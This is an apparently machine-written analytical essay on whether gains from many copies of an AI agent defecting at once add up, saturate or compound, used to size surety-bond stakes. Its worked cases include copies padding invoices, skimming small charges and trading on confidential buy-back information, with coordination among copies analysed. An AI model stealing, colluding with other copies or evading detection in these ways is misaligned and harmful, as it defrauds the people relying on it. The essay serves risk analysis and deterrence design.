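# Do the gains from many AI instances defecting at once add up, level off or compound?

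## What is being added up when many instances defect at once?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as placing orders, moving money, or writing and running code. One proposal for making agents trustworthy works like a surety bond. The agent, or the party behind it, puts up a stake (money or something else of value) and forfeits it if someone finds that the agent broke a commitment. If the stake is larger than anything the agent could gain by cheating, cheating leaves it worse off.

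Suppose a thousand firms each use a copy of the same model to pay their suppliers. One copy acting alone could divert $10,000 before anyone stopped it, so each copy carries a stake of just over $10,000, and the thousand stakes total about $10 million. We can't tell from the $10,000 figure whether those stakes would cover the gains if all the copies stole on the same day. The copies might take $10 million between them. They might take far less if a single payment processor carries all the transfers and halts them after the first few hundred thousand dollars. They might also take far more if a thousand copies can do something together that one copy can't do alone.

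Companies already run many copies of a few models. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warn that groups of agents can have capabilities or goals that no member has, and that developers test their systems one at a time. They called this topic speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the warning for agents that work across company boundaries, where a dangerous joint capability could arise from interaction alone. A stake sized to one copy also relies on testing systems one at a time.

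### The gain function

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task, accounts and stake. *Defection* means breaking a commitment to gain something at the expense of those who relied on it. The *stand-alone gain*, V(1), is what one instance gets by defecting when no other instance does. The *total gain*, V(n), is the combined amount that n instances get when they defect at the same time. Both are measured after subtracting the resources used to carry out the defection.

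The gains are *additive* if V(n) equals n times V(1), *saturating* if it is smaller, and *compounding* if it is larger. The table gives an invented example of each. The total grows with the square root of n in the saturating row and with n to the power 1.5 in the compounding row.

| Regime | V(1) | V(10) | V(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Saturating | $10,000 | $31,600 | $100,000 |
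| Compounding | $10,000 | $316,000 | $10,000,000 |

At a thousand instances, the same rules give $10 million if gains add up, $316,000 if they level off and $316 million if they compound. If the group's stakes total just over $10 million, the additive group roughly breaks even, the saturating group forfeits more than thirty times what it gains, and the compounding group nets about $306 million. This assumes that every defector forfeits its stake. If defectors have any chance of escaping, each regime requires a larger stake.

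### Merging groups and adding members

Game theorists study this problem using coalitional games, which assign to every possible group S a value v(S), the amount its members can obtain by acting together. Oyama's (2023) *Cores of Convex Games*, lecture notes on Lloyd Shapley's 1971 paper of the same name, defines a game as superadditive if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) for any two groups S and T with no member in common. This means two separate groups gain at least as much merged as apart. Copies of one model are interchangeable, so only the size of the group matters. If V(n) is the value of a group of n instances, the condition becomes V(a) + V(b) ≤ V(a + b). Applying it one instance at a time gives V(n) ≥ n × V(1).

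Rising marginal gains are a stronger condition than superadditivity. The marginal gain is what the next instance adds, V(n + 1) − V(n). A game is convex if a newcomer always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. According to the summary of Shapley's *Cores of Convex Games*, the incentives for joining a coalition in such a game increase as the coalition grows. Every convex game is superadditive, but the converse doesn't hold.

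In one of Oyama's games, each of two players can get 1 alone and the pair can get 3. We can add two more players and let three of them get 4 and all four get 5. With three players the game is still superadditive, since a pair and a loner get 3 + 1 = 4 apart and 4 merged, but marginal gains have already started to fall, because the second player added 2 and the third only 1. With four players the game is no longer superadditive, since two pairs working on separate targets would get 6 and the merged group gets 5. Yet 5 is still more than four times the stand-alone gain of 1, so the group of four counts as compounding. So even when gains compound, defectors may do better in several small groups than in the largest possible one, if there are enough targets.

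Against many real targets, gains compound at some group sizes and level off at others. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985), a study of how people combine to get things from authorities, describes the S-shaped curve that economists usually assume for joint efforts. Early contributions achieve little because they go on start-up costs, then returns rise, and finally they shrink because there is little left to gain. The paper's example is residents telephoning city hall about a pothole. In a poor district with little political influence, twenty calls bring the chance of a repair to 0.01, forty bring it to 0.1, and sixty bring it to 0.9. The third batch of twenty adds 0.8, and all later calls together can add at most 0.1. In a middle-class district, the first call brings the chance to 0.4, the second to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, so returns diminish from the start.

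The gains from defecting instances can follow the same shape. Suppose a target holds $1,010,000 and n instances defecting together gain V(n) = $1,010,000 × n² / (n² + 100). The stand-alone gain, V(1), is then $10,000, as in the case of the thousand firms.

| Instances | V(n) | n × V(1) | Added by the last instance | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $267,400 | $60,000 | $65,400 | Compounding |
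| 10 | $505,000 | $100,000 | $53,000 | Compounding |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $200 | Additive |
| 1,000 | $1,009,900 | $10,000,000 | $0.20 | Saturating |

The sixth instance adds more than any other, and marginal gains fall from there on. The group still stays in the compounding regime until it reaches a hundred instances, because it takes that many for the smaller later gains to offset the early surplus. Merging two equal groups slightly increases their combined take when each has seven instances, but reduces it when each has eight.

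If all thousand firms' copies went after this target, they would take about $1 million and forfeit $10 million. If only ten did, they would take $505,000 and forfeit $100,000. A small group can therefore take more than it forfeits, even when the stakes of all the copies total about ten times what they could take together. So the regime depends on both the target and the number of instances, and a test with ten copies may reveal very little about a thousand.

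### The defectors' gain and the victims' loss

V(n) counts what the defectors gain and leaves out what their victims lose, which is often much more. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates criminal revenue from the cost to society, which it divides into direct losses to victims, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defences. A thief who strips copper wire from a railway signalling system may earn a little cash and leave a repair bill in the tens of thousands. The botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

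A more recent case has a similar gap. In February 2024 a ransomware gang halted the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large part of American medicine. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, confirmed paying a ransom, which was widely reported to be $22 million, according to The Stack. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. That is about 140 times the reported ransom, not counting any losses to hospitals and patients.

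Gain and harm can also scale differently in the same event. If ten thieves each strip copper wire from a different stretch of one railway line, the copper adds up, but the disruption hardly grows after the first theft has closed the line. If they each cut a different line into the same city, the copper still adds up, but the disruption compounds because passengers lose their detours too. A report that damage grew disproportionately is therefore no evidence that V(n) did.

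Deterrence depends on the gain because a would-be defector weighs it against the stake, but the gain isn't necessarily the best basis for setting the stake. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) compares charging wrongdoers their gain with charging them for the harm they cause. When courts measure perfectly, either rule deters every act that does more harm than good. But under the gain-based rule, a court that estimates a $1,000 gain at $950 leaves the wrongdoer $50 ahead, whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000. In the paper's example, a million people face gains and harms between $1 and $100. Measurement errors of at most $1 reduce social welfare by 32% under the gain-based rule and by less than 1% under the harm-based rule.

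Setting every stake by V(1) risks this kind of error on a larger scale. In the S-shaped example, ten instances gain $50,500 each, five times the figure used to set their stakes. Stakes based on harm would leave a wide margin for such errors, but someone would have to lock up the money in advance, which a court award doesn't require. In a case like Change Healthcare, that would mean setting aside about 140 times what the thief took.

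### What a group could take and what it does take

V(n) can mean either the most that n instances could take if they followed a perfect plan, which is how coalitional game theory defines the value of a group, or what they take when each acts for itself. These two amounts can differ greatly.

A payment system might let through up to ten fraudulent transfers a minute, while an eleventh sets off an alarm that blocks them all. A hundred instances with a perfect plan send exactly ten transfers every minute, and all ten succeed. Without a plan, each instance might try at random in one minute out of ten. They still average ten attempts a minute, but in about 42% of minutes they make more than ten and none succeed, so the average number of successful transfers falls to 4.6 a minute. If all hundred respond to the same cue in the same minute, none of their transfers succeed. An extra instance can therefore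 lower the total when there is no plan, but not under a perfect plan, which can leave that instance idle.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents facing a version of this problem. Each agent decides at every step whether to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. When the resource was scarce, a greater diversity of models made overload worse, so similarity between agents was not the main cause, although the example of the hundred copies above might suggest it.

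A stake meant to hold in the worst case has to be set against the higher figure, the gain from a perfect plan, while a forecast of likely losses should use the lower one. Nobody knows how close copies of one model would come to the higher figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects that collectives of very capable agents, possibly all copies of one agent, could exchange information fast enough to coordinate closely. But it also considers it an open question how much, if anything, a group of identical language models gains from working together.

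### Defecting alike and defecting together

In *correlated defection*, many instances defect because they are alike or see the same thing. For example, a thousand copies might steal on the same day, without having agreed to, because each found the same flaw in its firm's payment software and reasoned about it in the same way. In *coordinated defection*, instances follow a joint plan, dividing the work or timing their actions. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated only if information reaches both, but that the information may come from a common cause instead of a message. Shared training is one such cause, so an investigator who searches the logs may find no messages between the copies.

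The two can be hard to tell apart. Economists call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not, but Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for agents whose communication is so unlike that of humans. One of their cases is the German petrol market, where many stations adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

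Some joint gains require only that the instances' behavior be correlated. For example, a shared trigger can make many instances flood a website with traffic at the same time until it fails. Correlation is not enough when instances must do different things, such as one distracting a fraud team while another moves the money, because identical copies that respond identically to the same event will all do the same task.

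Coordination also changes who weighs the gain against the stake. A copy acting for itself compares its own share of V(n) with its own stake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent agents. That party collects all of V(n) and compares it with the sum of the stakes. It can accept a loss on nine hundred of its instances if the other hundred gain more than the nine hundred lose.

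## When do the gains simply add up?

Gains add up when the amount each instance takes doesn't depend on how many others defect. The group must therefore not be able to do anything that a single copy can't. Four further conditions are needed to keep the total from falling short of the sum. The instances must steal from separate victims, so that one theft doesn't leave less for the next. They must not need a common buyer for what they take. Catching one of them must not help anyone stop the rest. They must not compete for a limited resource, such as bank accounts that can receive stolen money. When these conditions fail, the total can still equal the sum by coincidence. In the S-shaped example, this happened at exactly a hundred instances but not at other group sizes.

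### A thousand padded invoices

Suppose a thousand companies each use a copy of the same model as a purchasing agent. Each copy pads its employer's invoices by $500 a month and sends the difference to an account it controls. The gains add up partly because each copy takes from a separate budget, though fifty copies at one company would share a budget. The copies also take money directly, so they have nothing to sell. If they ordered surplus laptops to resell, a thousand sellers might push the price down.

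There are only so many accounts that can receive the money, but a thousand copies probably wouldn't use them all up. In 2010 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sued over a card fraud that hit more than a million people. The fraudsters allegedly moved all the payments through only 16 sham companies, set up with help from at least 14 people they had recruited by spam email.

The first assumption to fail is that catching one copy leaves the others alone. It usually holds for human fraudsters, because finding a dishonest bookkeeper at one firm reveals nothing about the bookkeeper at the next. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, with total losses above $3.4 billion, and that total is mostly a sum of unconnected thefts. But *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026),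 from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that agents with the same model and similar context act very much alike. The similarity that leads copies to defect together therefore also gives an auditor who catches one padding invoices good reason to warn every other company that uses the model.

That discovery would come early. ACFE found that billing schemes, in which someone gets an employer to pay false or inflated invoices, last a median of 14 months before anyone detects them. If the risk of discovery is the same every month, the average is about 20 months, so a copy taking $500 a month would take about $10,000 on average. With a thousand copies, there is an even chance that someone discovers one within about ten hours.

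A constant risk of discovery fits ACFE's data fairly well. It implies that 29% of frauds come to light within six months, and 33% did. But companies don't check invoices continuously, so the risk may be lower at first. If it starts at zero and rises steadily, the first discovery takes about two weeks. ACFE's sample also leaves out frauds that nobody detected, and its typical billing scheme took $6,400 a month, so thefts of $500 might last longer. Even if they last ten times as long, someone would probably catch the first of the thousand thefts within five months.

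The group's total then depends on how quickly a discovery at one company stops the copies at all the others. Until the first discovery, n copies steal n times as fast as one copy but have, on average, only one nth as long. Together they take V(1), whatever n is. After that, each of the other n − 1 copies keeps stealing until someone catches it separately or a general shutdown arrives d months later. With a constant monthly risk λ, which is about 5% here, this gives:

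V(n) = V(1) × [1 + (n − 1) × (1 − e^(−λd))]

| Delay before the general shutdown | V(10) | V(1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One week | $11,000 | $123,000 |
| One month | $14,300 | $493,000 |
| One year | $50,300 | $4.5 million |
| No general shutdown | $100,000 | $10 million |

With a month's delay, every copy after the first adds about $483, roughly a twentieth of the $10,000 it would gain alone. The total still rises in a straight line as copies join, so the gains could look additive on a plot of losses against copies even though they aren't.

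### Large frauds made of small ones

In real frauds, the gains have come close to simply adding up when each victim lost too little to raise an alarm. In the FTC's case, the charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and most people didn't notice or contest them. IEEE Spectrum's *Stealing Millions 25 Cents at a Time* reports 1.35 million charges over four years, of which cardholders disputed 78,724, or about 6%. Tens of thousands of people had noticed something wrong, but for years their complaints didn't lead to a general warning. The scheme stopped when a court froze the assets of all 16 companies at once.

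A larger card fraud followed the same pattern. According to Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates cross-border prosecutions, three networks took at least €300 million between 2016 and 2021 by charging people for fake online subscriptions. They kept the charges below €50 a month to avoid suspicion. *Operation Chargeback*, which describes the same investigation, reports 4.3 million cardholders, so the average loss was about €70. The networks attempted more than €750 million in charges. They depended on four payment providers, and some of the providers' executives allegedly colluded with them.

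A central payer can end this kind of fraud much sooner. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes an alleged scheme that used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to bill $10.6 billion for urinary catheters and other equipment. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, was due to pay about $4.45 billion of this, but investigators spotted the unusual billing and blocked all but about $41 million. Private insurers that sell supplemental cover to Medicare patients paid about $900 million, about 22 times Medicare's loss.

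CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* describes the agency's response to false catheter claims from 15 suppliers. Patients' calls were among the early warnings. The agency withheld payments, expelled all 15 suppliers and replaced hundreds of thousands of patient numbers the fraudsters had used. Each call concerned one patient's bill, but the response also cut off the suppliers' claims for every other patient.

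These frauds are an imperfect model of a thousand copies, because organized groups ran them and relied on a few shared companies that a court or agency could shut down. Copies that defect without a plan might not share any such companies, but the company that supplies their model could still stop them all if someone told it what to look for.

### A search for software flaws

One measured result in Anthropic's multi-agent research also looks nearly additive. The researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to different sections of the projects' core code.

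With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and it kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. The independent agents found 21 while processing 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two approaches to be similarly efficient. If all the group's tokens are counted, it found about five core-code flaws per million tokens, against about three for the independent agents, so coordination may have helped a little.

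Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is few compared with 266 but more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found. If those 21 are a fair sample, the group had already found over half of the flaws in the core code, and a longer search there would eventually have found new ones more slowly. The true share may be lower, because easy flaws are more likely to be found by both searches. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, reports that with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, the group found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with 3 in common.

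The flaws that searchers find may keep adding up only while there is fresh code to search. Searchers who all choose the same target without consulting one another do find the same flaws. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, several researchers using AI routinely find the same flaw at once, often on the same day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the kernel developer Willy Tarreau as saying that duplicate reports, which had never happened before, now arrive daily.

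The experiment also didn't vary the number of coordinating agents. The constant rate over time means doubling the work roughly doubled the finds, but it doesn't show what 90 agents would find in the same time, or what one agent would find alone. Anthropic expects specialization and coordination to outperform uncoordinated search in future, which would make finds compound.

Finding flaws is also only one step toward a gain. A thief has to turn a flaw into a working attack, find a victim with something worth taking and get the proceeds out. A second flaw may add nothing if the first already opens a company's payment system, and when an attack needs two flaws, either may be worthless alone. Other steps can also limit the total gain, as reviewing and fixing flaws have for defenders. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic collected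 23,019 possible flaws in 281 projects, but outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 by May 2026, and 97 fixes had reached the software.

Money would be a better measure of gains. Anthropic's SCONE-bench benchmark counts the simulated dollars that agents steal from 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain. But it tests attacks on each contract separately and adds up the gains, so it doesn't test whether simultaneous thefts would interfere with one another.

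### The same expected loss, a different worst case

The shared alarm limits slow thefts like invoice padding. If every copy instead takes $10,000 in a single transfer on the same day, the theft may be over before anyone can raise an alarm. Acting at the same time can therefore let the gains still add up, and it also changes the risk.

Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year and takes $10,000 if it does. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $100,000. It is the same whether the instances decide independently or all defect together, as long as each one's chance stays at 1%.

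| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of no loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $193,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of losing $10 million at once | Practically zero | 1% |

Much weaker correlation can still be dangerous. Suppose a shared trigger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making every copy defect, and otherwise each copy defects independently with a chance of about 0.9%. The expected loss is still $100,000 and the correlation between any two copies is only about 0.1, but the chance of losing the full $10 million is now one in a thousand.

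Adding more copies doesn't dilute the risk from a shared shock. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves this using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Let p be the chance of a shared shock, M the loss it causes per agent, μ the average loss per agent from everything else, and q the fraction of outcomes counted as worst cases. If p is no larger than q, expected shortfall per agent approaches Mp/q + μ as the number of agents grows. With M = $10,000, p = q = 1% and μ = 0, that is $10,000 per agent, a hundred times the expected loss of $100. If the agents' losses were independent instead, expected shortfall per agent would fall towards $100 as agents were added, to $193 with a thousand agents and about $103 with a million.

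The monograph also considers agents that react to one another. If each agent's harm rises by 50 cents for every dollar of average harm among its peers, both the expected loss and the expected shortfall double. Correlation that arises this way does raise the expected loss. The monograph doesn't estimate how strongly real agents react, and its numerical examples are illustrative.

Stakes of $10,000 that the instances have locked up themselves would still match the amount stolen. The danger is greater when someone else guarantees the stakes. A bonding company with $200,000 in reserve could cover the losses in more than 99.8% of years if the instances defect independently, but it could pay only 2% of the losses if they all defect together.

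Insurers face the same problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence between losses among six conditions for insuring a risk, and identifies dependence on a few AI models as the clearest new threat to that independence. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates this risk as low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it from their policies, but predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers and give agents higher-stakes work.

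## How does market depth limit what a group can take?

A copy that diverts cash has nothing to sell, but a defector can obtain many other gains only by trading. A copy that misuses confidential information has to buy the relevant shares, and one that steals tokens has to find a buyer. When many copies all buy or all sell the same thing, each one worsens the price for the others, so their combined gains level off. How soon this happens depends on market depth, which is how much traders can buy or sell before the price moves by a given amount.

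Suppose copies of one model work for several firms advising a company on a share buy-back. Each copy learns that the company will soon offer to buy back its shares at 0.5% above today's price, and each has committed not to trade on what it learns. A copy that breaks this commitment buys shares now and sells them to the company later. Let G(n) be the total gain when n copies do this.

### How buying raises the price

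Many exchanges run on a limit order book, which *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021) describes as a set of queues. A limit order sets the worst price a trader will accept and waits in the book until someone takes it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Suppose sellers are offering 1,000 shares at each of three prices, $20.00, $20.01 and $20.02. A market order for 3,000 shares takes them all at an average of $20.01, and the next buyer has to pay more than $20.02. This price change, caused by the trader's own buying, is called market impact. Three buyers taking 1,000 shares each would pay the same total and leave the book in the same state.

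Visible offers are small compared with a day's trading. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the most liquid Tokyo stocks, the amount available at the best price is about one ten-thousandth of the daily volume. In a stock that trades $1 billion a day, that would be $100,000. Anyone who wants to trade millions therefore splits the order into pieces. An order for a tenth of the day's volume typically took about 90 minutes to complete. New sellers arrive between the pieces, but they tend to ask for a higher price after each sale.

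The classic explanation of why they ask for more is in Kyle (1985), *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. In the model, one insider knows what a share will be worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers, the dealers who fill everyone's orders, see only the total, so they can't tell the insider's purchases from random ones. But a large total makes it more likely that the insider is buying, so they raise the price in proportion to it:

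price = p₀ + λ × (net purchases)

Here p₀ is the starting price, and 1/λ is the depth, meaning the net purchases that raise the price by one dollar. In equilibrium, λ is half the standard deviation of the share's value divided by the standard deviation of the noise trading. More noise trading makes the market deeper because it hides the insider's trades better.

An insider who buys x shares worth v each expects to make (v − p₀ − λx) × x. This profit is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which, as Kyle (2023) points out in *Market Microstructure Invariance*, is half the quantity that would bring the price to v. The maximum profit is (v − p₀)²/(4λ), so it is proportional to depth (1/λ). If fifty copies know the same v and market makers don't change λ, together they can make at most this same amount.

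### The square-root law

In real markets, the impact of large orders grows more slowly than Kyle's straight line. On average it is close to

price change = Yσ√(Q/V)

where Q is the amount traded, V is the daily volume, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price movement) and Y is a number near 1. In a stock with 2% volatility, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%.

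Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this on every account that traded liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Their data showed which account had sent each order, so they could add up the pieces of a large trade. They estimated the exponent, which should be 0.5 under the law, for 2,299 stocks, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a system change in 2015. The average was 0.489. Simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 also gave 0.489, so the shortfall seems to come from the estimation method. Across 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493.

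Y is less settled than the exponent. In the same survey, Y averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across traders. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) studied 178 days of trading in Apple shares. A square root fitted the data much better than a straight line, but Y was 0.69 before a correction for bias and 0.34 after it. The data didn't identify traders, so Vasaikar had to infer which orders belonged together.

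Trading more slowly doesn't reduce the price impact much either. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, stress that two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact even if one takes ten times as long as the other. The formula gives the same answer for purchases spread over several days. Over four days, market volume is four times as large, but volatility only doubles because typical price movements grow with the square root of time. The two effects cancel out because the formula divides by the square root of volume.

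Researchers still disagree about why the law holds, and the answer could matter for a one-off defection. Julius Bonart has proposed that it holds because the market adjusts to each participant's regular stream of orders. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that, on one reading of this theory, an isolated order shouldn't follow the law. The copies' purchase before the buy-back would be an isolated order. But Bouchaud and colleagues add that this prediction doesn't seem to fit the data they know of, and that it would be very hard to tell who made which trades in an anonymous market.

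### Why splitting a trade among copies doesn't help

A group probably can't reduce its effect on the price by splitting one big purchase into fifty small ones. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) analysed 7.7 million large orders that institutional investors placed in US stocks between 2007 and 2010. On a typical day, about five of these orders were under way in the same stock. The paper fitted a formula that covered two possibilities: either each order has its own square-root impact and the impacts add up, or the orders add up first and the total has a square-root impact. The second fitted best. The price responded to net flow (purchases minus sales) and not to how many investors it came from.

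Fifty copies buying $1.25 million each should therefore move the price as far as one trader buying $62.5 million. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* builds the same principle into a model of trading, where ten traders who each have a tenth of the capital together have the same impact as one trader with all of it. This finding is about averages, and a single day's prices would reveal little about it, because net flow explained less than 1% of the variation in daily price changes in the data of Bucci and colleagues.

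Maitrier and colleagues tested the role of identity more directly. They randomly reassigned the trader labels on real Tokyo orders, then grouped the orders by their new labels. No single trader had placed or planned the resulting "large orders", yet they followed the same square-root law. If the price response doesn't depend on whether orders belong together, fifty copies would move the price as much as one trader sending the same orders.

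A copy can also misjudge its costs by testing the market alone. If other copies are already buying, it pays a price that their purchases have raised, even on a tiny order. Ordinary investors mostly avoid this problem because their orders tend to cancel out. Bucci and colleagues estimate a correlation of only about 0.025 between different asset managers' buying and selling on the same day. By contrast, copies acting on the same secret would all buy. Lillo cites a study of the same kind of data in which trading with the crowd cost up to 0.4 times a stock's volatility. With 2% volatility, that is 0.8%, more than the 0.5% the copies hope to make.

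Splitting the trade among different stocks helps if the copies have a separate secret about each one. Lillo reports that trading in one asset also moves the prices of others, but by about a fifth as much as it moves the asset's own price. If the stocks are largely unrelated, fifty copies with fifty secrets could gain close to fifty times what one copy would gain alone.

### Fifty copies with one secret

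In this example, the stock has a daily volume V of $1 billion and a volatility σ of 2%, and Y = 1. The shares are worth 0.5% more than their price, so the mispricing m is 0.5%. Each firm's trading limit lets its copy buy $1.25 million of shares.

The price rises as the copies buy, so they pay less on average than the final price. If the price has risen in proportion to √x after the first x dollars of purchases, the average rise they pay is two thirds of the final rise, because the average of √x between 0 and Q is ⅔√Q. The total gain from buying Q dollars' worth is then

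G = Q × (m − ⅔σ√(Q/V))

One copy buys $1.25 million worth, or 0.125% of the day's volume, and raises the price by about 0.07%. It pays an average of 0.047% extra, which leaves a gain of 0.453%, or about $5,660.

| Copies | Amount bought | Final price rise | G(n) | n × G(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.25 million | 0.07% | $5,660 | $5,660 |
| 10 | $12.5 million | 0.22% | $43,900 | $56,600 |
| 25 | $31.25 million | 0.35% | $82,600 | $142,000 |
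| 50 | $62.5 million | 0.50% | $104,000 | $283,000 |
| 100 | $125 million | 0.71% | $35,700 | $566,000 |
| 112 | $140 million | 0.75% | $1,600 | $634,000 |

The second copy adds about $5,170 and the fiftieth about $30. The total peaks at fifty copies because the share price then reaches the buy-back price, so any further share costs more than it will sell for. Later purchases reduce the gains on earlier ones, and with 113 copies the group loses money. Square-root impact grows more slowly than linear impact, but the gains still aren't additive, because doubling the purchases raises the price change by 41% and the total cost of impact by 183%.

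How strongly the gains level off depends on the trading limits. Without a limit, a single copy could buy $62.5 million and make the whole $104,000, and the other 49 copies would add nothing. A test that restricted a copy to small trades would measure a stand-alone gain of $5,660, but it would not show that one copy could make the full amount without the limit.

The group's maximum profit is m³V/(3Y²σ²), so it grows with the cube of m, the size of the secret. If the buy-back price were 1% above the market instead of 0.5%, one copy limited to $1.25 million would make about twice as much, but the group's maximum would be eight times as large, at $833,000, and reaching it would mean buying a quarter of the day's volume. The maximum also falls as Y rises. At the original 0.5%, it is about $147,000, reached with 71 copies, if Y is Tokyo's stock average of 0.84, and about $46,000, reached with 22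 copies, if Y is the trader average of 1.5.

This maximum applies to each secret, not to the copies' total profit. Market impact fades once the buying stops. Lillo cites research in which about two thirds of the peak impact remained at the end of the day and about one third after fifty days. The copies could therefore return to the same stock later with a new secret and find much of its depth restored.

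### Where the law stops holding

Bucci and colleagues found that impact closely follows the square root of order size for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Impact is closer to proportional to size for smaller orders, and seems to level off or even fall for larger ones. They suspect it levels off because traders buy more when the price is falling, which makes large orders look cheaper than they are. Maitrier and colleagues also saw impact level off for very large orders, and suggest that other traders may notice such an order and take the other side.

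In the example, one copy trades 0.125% of the volume and fifty trade 6.25%, so the stand-alone gain and the peak are both within the range. The gain reaches zero outside the range, at 112 copies, which would buy 14% of the volume. If impact stopped growing at 10%, the gain would reach zero at about 127 copies instead. The peak would not move, because the price would already have passed the buy-back price by 10%.

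### Trading too much without a plan

The $104,000 assumes that the copies together buy the best total amount. Suppose instead that there are no trading limits, all the copies buy over the same period at the same average price, and each chooses the amount q that maximises its own profit:

q × (m − ⅔σ√(Q/V))

Here Q is the total bought by all the copies. When a copy buys a little more, it earns the remaining margin on the extra shares but raises the price of all the shares that the group is buying. It counts only the part of this cost that falls on its own purchases, which is 1/N of the total if there are N identical copies. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero, and then q to Q/N, gives an average cost of

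⅔σ√(Q/V) = m / (1 + 1/(2N))

With one copy, the average cost is two thirds of the mispricing, as in the best plan. With fifty, it is 99% of it.

| Copies, each acting for itself | Amount bought | Group's gain | Gain with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62.5 million | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| 2 | $90 million | $90,000 | $104,000 |
| 10 | $128 million | $30,400 | $104,000 |
| 50 | $138 million | $6,800 | $104,000 |

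Fifty copies keep about $6,800 in total, or $136 each. The exact amounts are uncertain because the copies buy nearly 14% of the day's volume, which is outside the range where the law fits well. Coordination would raise their total about fifteenfold, even in a market where gains level off, but no plan could raise it above $104,000.

Farmer finds the same problem with linear impact and compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. With a fixed λ, fifty insiders who each choose their own amount together make 4 × 50/51², or about 8%, of what one would make alone. In Kyle's one-round model, market makers who know how many insiders there are make the market deeper, and the fifty together make about 28%. But repeated trading favours a lone insider, who can trade on the secret slowly. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived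 Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that several insiders with the same information race to use it, so most of it reaches the price very quickly.

Watching one another would only partly solve the problem. *Closed-Loop Nash Competition for Liquidity* (Micheli, Muhle-Karbe and Neuman, 2021) models identical traders who follow the same signal. They trade more than they would if a central planner set everyone's trades. They do better when each accounts for how the others would react to a change in its own trades, but the improvement is modest for realistic market conditions.

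Trading limits meant to contain each copy can accidentally help the group, by acting like a cartel's quotas. If each of fifty copies would otherwise buy $2.8 million but its firm allows only $1.25 million, the group buys exactly the amount that maximises its total gain, which rises from $6,800 to $104,000. With a hundred copies, the same limit would let the group buy too much, and its total gain would fall to $35,700.

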